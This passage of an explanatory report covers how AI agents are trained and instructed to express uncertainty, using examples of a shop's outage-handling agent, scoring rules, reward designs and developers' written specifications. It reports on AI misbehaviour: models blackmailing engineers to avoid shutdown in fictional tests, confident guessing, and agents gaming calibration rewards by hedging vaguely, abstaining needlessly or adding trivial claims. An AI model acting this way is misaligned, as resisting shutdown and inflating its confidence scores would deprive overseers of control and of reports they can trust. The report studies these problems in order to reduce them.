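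Asking first does leave a record. If the operator writes "I think it's the network" at 18:20 and approves a database restart at 18:25, a colleague can see that the operator changed their mind and ask why. Asking also brings out knowledge that the agent lacks, such as the developer's memory of editing the checkout program. But it takes time, so during an outage it makes sense to ask for only one line, and to skip the question when the next step is harmless.

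### Arguing both sides

In the trial, the agent influenced people by making an honest case for only one option, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. For 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The researchers suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, but they didn't test whether this works.

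Presenting the case for each side probably suits some decisions better than others. An operator deciding whether to switch to the standby checkout now or wait ten minutes for more evidence is making a judgement about risk, and can benefit from hearing both cases. But whether the database is faulty is a question of fact. If the agent thinks a fault is 5% likely, arguing for it as vigorously as against it would mislead the operator. For questions of fact, the agent's probabilities already show how much weight to give each possibility.

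Turner suggests explaining how the conclusions would change under alternative choices. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent could easily run all of them for the cooperative's board. If 15 cleared the 3–4% threshold, nobody would need to argue about how to weight the farms. If eight did, the board would know that the answer depended on judgement and could decide which measure of productivity it cared about. This removes much of the agent's opportunity to steer the conclusion, although the agent still chooses which alternatives to list.

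### Grading alarms

Sorting flags by urgency or probability can help an operator who can't read them all. Suppose the shop's agent marks 12 of its 109 flags red and the other 97 amber, and 6 of the red flags and 3 of the amber ones are real faults. An operator with an hour can read the 12 red flags and find 6 faults. Twelve flags picked at random would contain about one.

This works only if the agent's confidence reliably separates real problems from false alarms. If it doesn't, the red flags will be real about 8% of the time, like all the others, and the operator will soon learn to ignore the colour too. A shop can check this on past flags before turning the colours on.

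Grading has a weakness in complex domains because an agent tends to be surest of faults that resemble past ones, so it may well flag a new kind of fault as amber. If nobody reads the amber flags, the system will do worst on the cases that most need a person. Reading ten at random each day would help, and would also let the shop estimate how many real faults it is missing. Combining flags with a common source helps too. On the night of the shortened wait, separate flags would have made the login alarm and the slow-database alarm look unrelated, though both came from one problem.

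### Checking the overseers

Cornelißen reports that the trial's authors want organisations to identify which decisions need a person's own judgement, and to set aside time for them. A person who must approve everything spreads their attention evenly over hundreds of trivial approvals and a few serious ones. If the shop's operator has two hours a day for 240 approvals, each gets 30 seconds. If the agent handles the 220 that are easy to reverse, each of the remaining 20 gets six minutes.

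Judging from the payments in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, accountability can help, but only when people have a way to do better. If an operator has 109 flags and time to review only 50, penalising them for missing one will mostly teach them to click on every flag.

An organisation can also measure how much its staff defer to the agent. Herdağdelen and colleagues conclude that such measures are needed, and their method would work in a company. When both options in a decision are acceptable, the agent could favour one at random and the company could record how often staff followed it. To detect over-reliance on matters of fact, the company could occasionally insert a report with a known error, as long as somebody stops the operator before any harm is done. Staff should know that such tests take place, even if they don't know when.

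Low agreement wouldn't necessarily be a good result, since the radiologists who overrode a better tool gained nothing by doing so. The company therefore needs to compare how often staff accept sound reports with how often they accept flawed ones.

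## Training and instructing agents to report doubt

Developers influence how an agent reports doubt by training it and giving it written instructions. In the earlier experiments, many agents stated high confidence on tasks they were failing, or filled a gap in their instructions with a guess. The usual way of grading answers encourages both.

### Why guessing pays

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further, often with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely. In much of this training, and in most published tests, a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Suppose the shop's agent has a 30% chance of correctly guessing the cause of an outage. Guessing scores 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the agent does better by guessing.

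In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They asked the older model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

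A penalty for wrong answers reverses the incentive. If an error costs 1 point, the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it is better to admit ignorance. To reward answers only above a chosen confidence t, the test needs a penalty of t / (1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, the expected score of answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

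| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

This is Chow's rule expressed as a way of scoring exams. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream tests to state the threshold in their instructions, so that the same model can answer freely when it is 50% and hold back when it is 90%. An operator could also state a threshold in a prompt, for example by telling the shop's agent to restart the database only if it is more than 85% sure. Kalai and colleagues don't test whether models follow such a threshold.

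Kalai and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives, not on an experiment. A developer whose model drops down a leaderboard by admitting doubt has a reason to train it to guess, but can still use a different reward in training. They also acknowledge that the scoring scheme treats all errors as equally bad, so wrongly restarting a program would lose as many points as wrongly deleting a year of orders.

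Another common kind of training can also discourage hedging. People compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often choose confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and the reward model learns this bias. This fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system again.

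### Labels from the model's own record

One remedy is to train the model on examples labelled with its own successes and failures. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set and compared its answers with the right ones. To each right answer they added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right and "I am unsure" if it hadn't, then trained the model on the result. The labels reflect what this model knows rather than how hard people find the question. A variant that needs no answer key has the model answer each question ten times, measures the entropy of the answers, and labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "unsure".

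Zhang and colleagues tested small models on questions with no right answer, such as those with a false premise. The models trained on these labels declined to answer 87–99% of the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1–35%, even though the prompt allowed them to decline. But a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

Results on answerable questions from new subjects were mixed. On one set of factual questions, a score for how well confidence ranked the answers rose from 64 to 77 for the largest model but fell from 78 to 75 for the mid-sized one.

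The labels have weaknesses too. Training shows the model the right answer to each question it got wrong, so it may learn a fact and learn to doubt it at the same time. A single attempt is also a noisy measure of what the model knows, because a question it gets right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of being labeled "sure".

Training agents on examples of refusal seems to have a limited effect on how often they refuse. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents that search for information before answering refused 11% to 13% of the time, whether refusals made up 10%, 20% or 30% of their training examples.

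Reinforcement learning changed their behaviour more. With no unanswerable questions in training, the agents refused 0.5% of test questions and got 47.2% right. With 20% unanswerable questions, they refused 29.3% and got 42.5% right. That is about 5 fewer right answers and 24 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is almost certainly the case for a restart that could take the shop offline.

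### Rewards for an accurate probability

A label of "sure" or "unsure" gives the operator less information than a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a stated confidence, then rewarded both. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The first part is the usual point for a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. To see why this favours honesty, suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. The expected reward is:

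p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true probability of being right. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward also favors giving the best answer. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%.

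Not every scoring rule works here. A logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities when used alone, but adding it to the point for a right answer can make it profitable to be wrong. For an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is:

0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

If the model instead gives an obviously wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration could encourage this.

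They trained the older model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including ones on mathematics, science and trivia.

| | Right, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Right, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
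|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence every time would produce the same figures. The Brier reward removed most of this overconfidence with little or no loss of accuracy.

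Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even without this reasoning.

It still sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers when the experimenters asked it the same question repeatedly. An operator who asked such an agent twice might hear that the database is probably at fault and then that the network probably is.

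### Training on what readers conclude

An outage report contains many claims, so one probability for the whole report isn't enough. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead reward a text for how well a reader can answer a related question after reading it. The training has two stages:

1. The model writes many drafts on the same topic, and a second model merges them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the drafts agree on a claim, the paragraph presents it with high confidence. The first model then learns to write such paragraphs directly.
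2. The model writes new paragraphs. A simulated reader uses each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

Suppose the shop's agent were trained this way. A report that leads the reader to give the true cause a 40% probability would receive a reward of ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92, while one that leaves the true cause at 5% would receive ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. Deliberate errors lower this logarithmic reward because they lower the probability that the reader gives to the true cause.

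Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia. Both human and simulated readers of its text made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions.

The reward measures forecasts because it is hard to trace a person's later decisions back to a text. Calibrated forecasts should help people decide well, but the experiment didn't test whether they do. Readers were also told to ignore what they already knew. An engineer on call would combine the report with their own knowledge of the system, so the same wording might affect them differently.

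Training on uncertain claims can also make a model vaguer. In a test on writing biographies, the models trained to express confidence made a higher share of true claims, but Band and colleagues attribute part of this increase to less precise claims. In one example, the model was unsure whether the racing-car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, but certain that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars. An agent at the shop could likewise be right more often by writing that "something is affecting the database".

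### Credit for abstaining

Another approach sets a reward for abstaining. A common version gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers on mathematics problems without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

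*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the training credit for abstaining on each question. The model attempts each question eight times and may abstain on some attempts. The method then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the credit for each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the model's answers that were right, not counting abstentions.

Suppose that an agent attempts the same question eight times, abstaining twice, answering correctly once and answering wrongly five times. Then p̂ = 1/6, and each abstention gets an extra 0.67, which roughly doubles its credit. If five answers are right and one is wrong, each abstention loses 0.67. Lin and colleagues describe this as rewarding abstention on trajectories that would have failed if the agent had continued, though the method estimates what would have happened from the other attempts at the question.

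The measured gains are small. The method scored better on abstention than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would produce. Each result came from one training run. All the tests used single questions, so they provide little evidence about when an agent should stop midway through an outage. A developer could restart a simulated outage from the same point several times to see how often the agent recovers, but couldn't do this with a live one.

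Too much abstention can also become permanent, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of why. As the model's chance of answering approaches zero, the reward has less and less effect on whether it answers, because there are hardly any answers to reward or penalise. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this pull fades for the same reason.

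An early attempt to train restraint in a security agent went poorly. Barnes trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with separate rewards for identifying the attack, containing it, ignoring planted instructions and working efficiently. The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and contained a wrong target in 70%. It therefore contained at least one wrong target in about 93% of the episodes in which it acted, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2, the worst of the larger models in the earlier comparison. Barnes calls the results preliminary, and without figures for the same model before training, readers can't tell whether the training helped.

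### Better numbers without better work

Lin and colleagues warn that training on uncertainty may encourage an agent to manipulate its uncertainty signal without fixing the underlying errors. For example, the agent could make vague claims or abstain needlessly. A developer can detect both by also measuring how specific the agent's reports are and how many tasks it completes.

A long task offers a less obvious way. Suppose an agent makes 20 claims during an outage. Nineteen are trivial checks with perfectly calibrated confidence, and the other is the diagnosis, which it states at 90% and gets right half the time. With the diagnosis in its own bin, the ECE over many such outages would be:

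(1/20) × |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.02

If the training reward averages calibration over all of an agent's claims, the agent can score well while being badly overconfident about the one claim that matters. It can also raise its score by adding trivial checks. Scoring diagnoses and irreversible actions separately would remove that incentive.

### What developers ask for in writing

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and the company also uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The comparison below uses the January 2026 constitution and the 2025 editions of the Model Spec.

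| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Stating confidence | Be calibrated and open about confidence and reasoning | Express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, usually in everyday language instead of percentages |
| Irreversible steps | Take special care with destructive actions, since the moment before one is often the best time to ask a person | Limit side effects, prefer reversible approaches and check before consequential steps |
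| Raising concerns | Voice the concern, suggest an alternative, ask for authorisation or decline, instead of taking drastic action alone | Point out the problem and respect the user's decision within the model's other rules |

The two agree on most of this. The clearest difference for an operator is that the Model Spec's default is everyday language, which matters because readers attach very different numbers to words such as "unlikely". An operator can override this default and ask for percentages.

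The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike right-or-wrong grading, this ranking places "I don't know" above an error. But it doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and how confident an agent should be before answering depends on those gaps.

Waiting for a person can hold up a long task, so the constitution encourages Claude to find ways to ask while continuing with other work, or to make choices that people can easily reverse. At the shop, the agent could ask whether to restart the database, then read more logs while it waits for an answer.

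A written rule shows what a developer wants, not what a model does, as the earlier experiments with vague instructions showed.

### Situations unlike the training data

In a complex domain, the agent will meet problems that its training didn't include. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the Brier reward kept only part of its good calibration on unfamiliar question sets. Even those questions had known answers, whereas an agent handling an outage may face a cause that nobody has identified.

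Calibration may also fail to carry over from one model to another. Companies often train a small, cheap model to imitate a larger one. Lin and colleagues point out that the small model will reach situations that the larger one would have avoided or handled better, so a confidence estimate fitted to the larger model may be too high for the small one. They found no study that measured this effect on estimates of whether an agent's task succeeds in the end.

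Research on ethical behaviour suggests that the kind of training matters. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

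Explanations seem to have been important here. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a second-hand account, reports that training on responses that included ethical reasoning cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 3%, while training on the same responses without the reasoning cut it only to 15%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice on dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test.

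If doubt works the same way, an agent may learn more from an explanation of why to pause than from many examples of pausing. For instance, it could learn that restarting a database can erase evidence nobody has read, and apply the same reasoning to a system it has never seen. But Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehaviour in ethical dilemmas, where the model can often recognise the right action. Better values alone wouldn't correct an agent that believes a wrong diagnosis.

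Some kinds of training carry over much better than others, so an agent that admits doubt in a test may not do so during a new kind of outage. A developer could check this by leaving whole types of fault out of the training data. *Cloud-OpsBench*, for example, has 57 types, so an agent could train on 40 and then diagnose faults from the other 17 without a list of permitted answers. If its confidence fell about as much as its accuracy on the new faults, that would be good evidence that it had learned to recognise unfamiliar problems. The test would still be easier than real work, because the new faults would come from the same two demonstration systems as the old ones.
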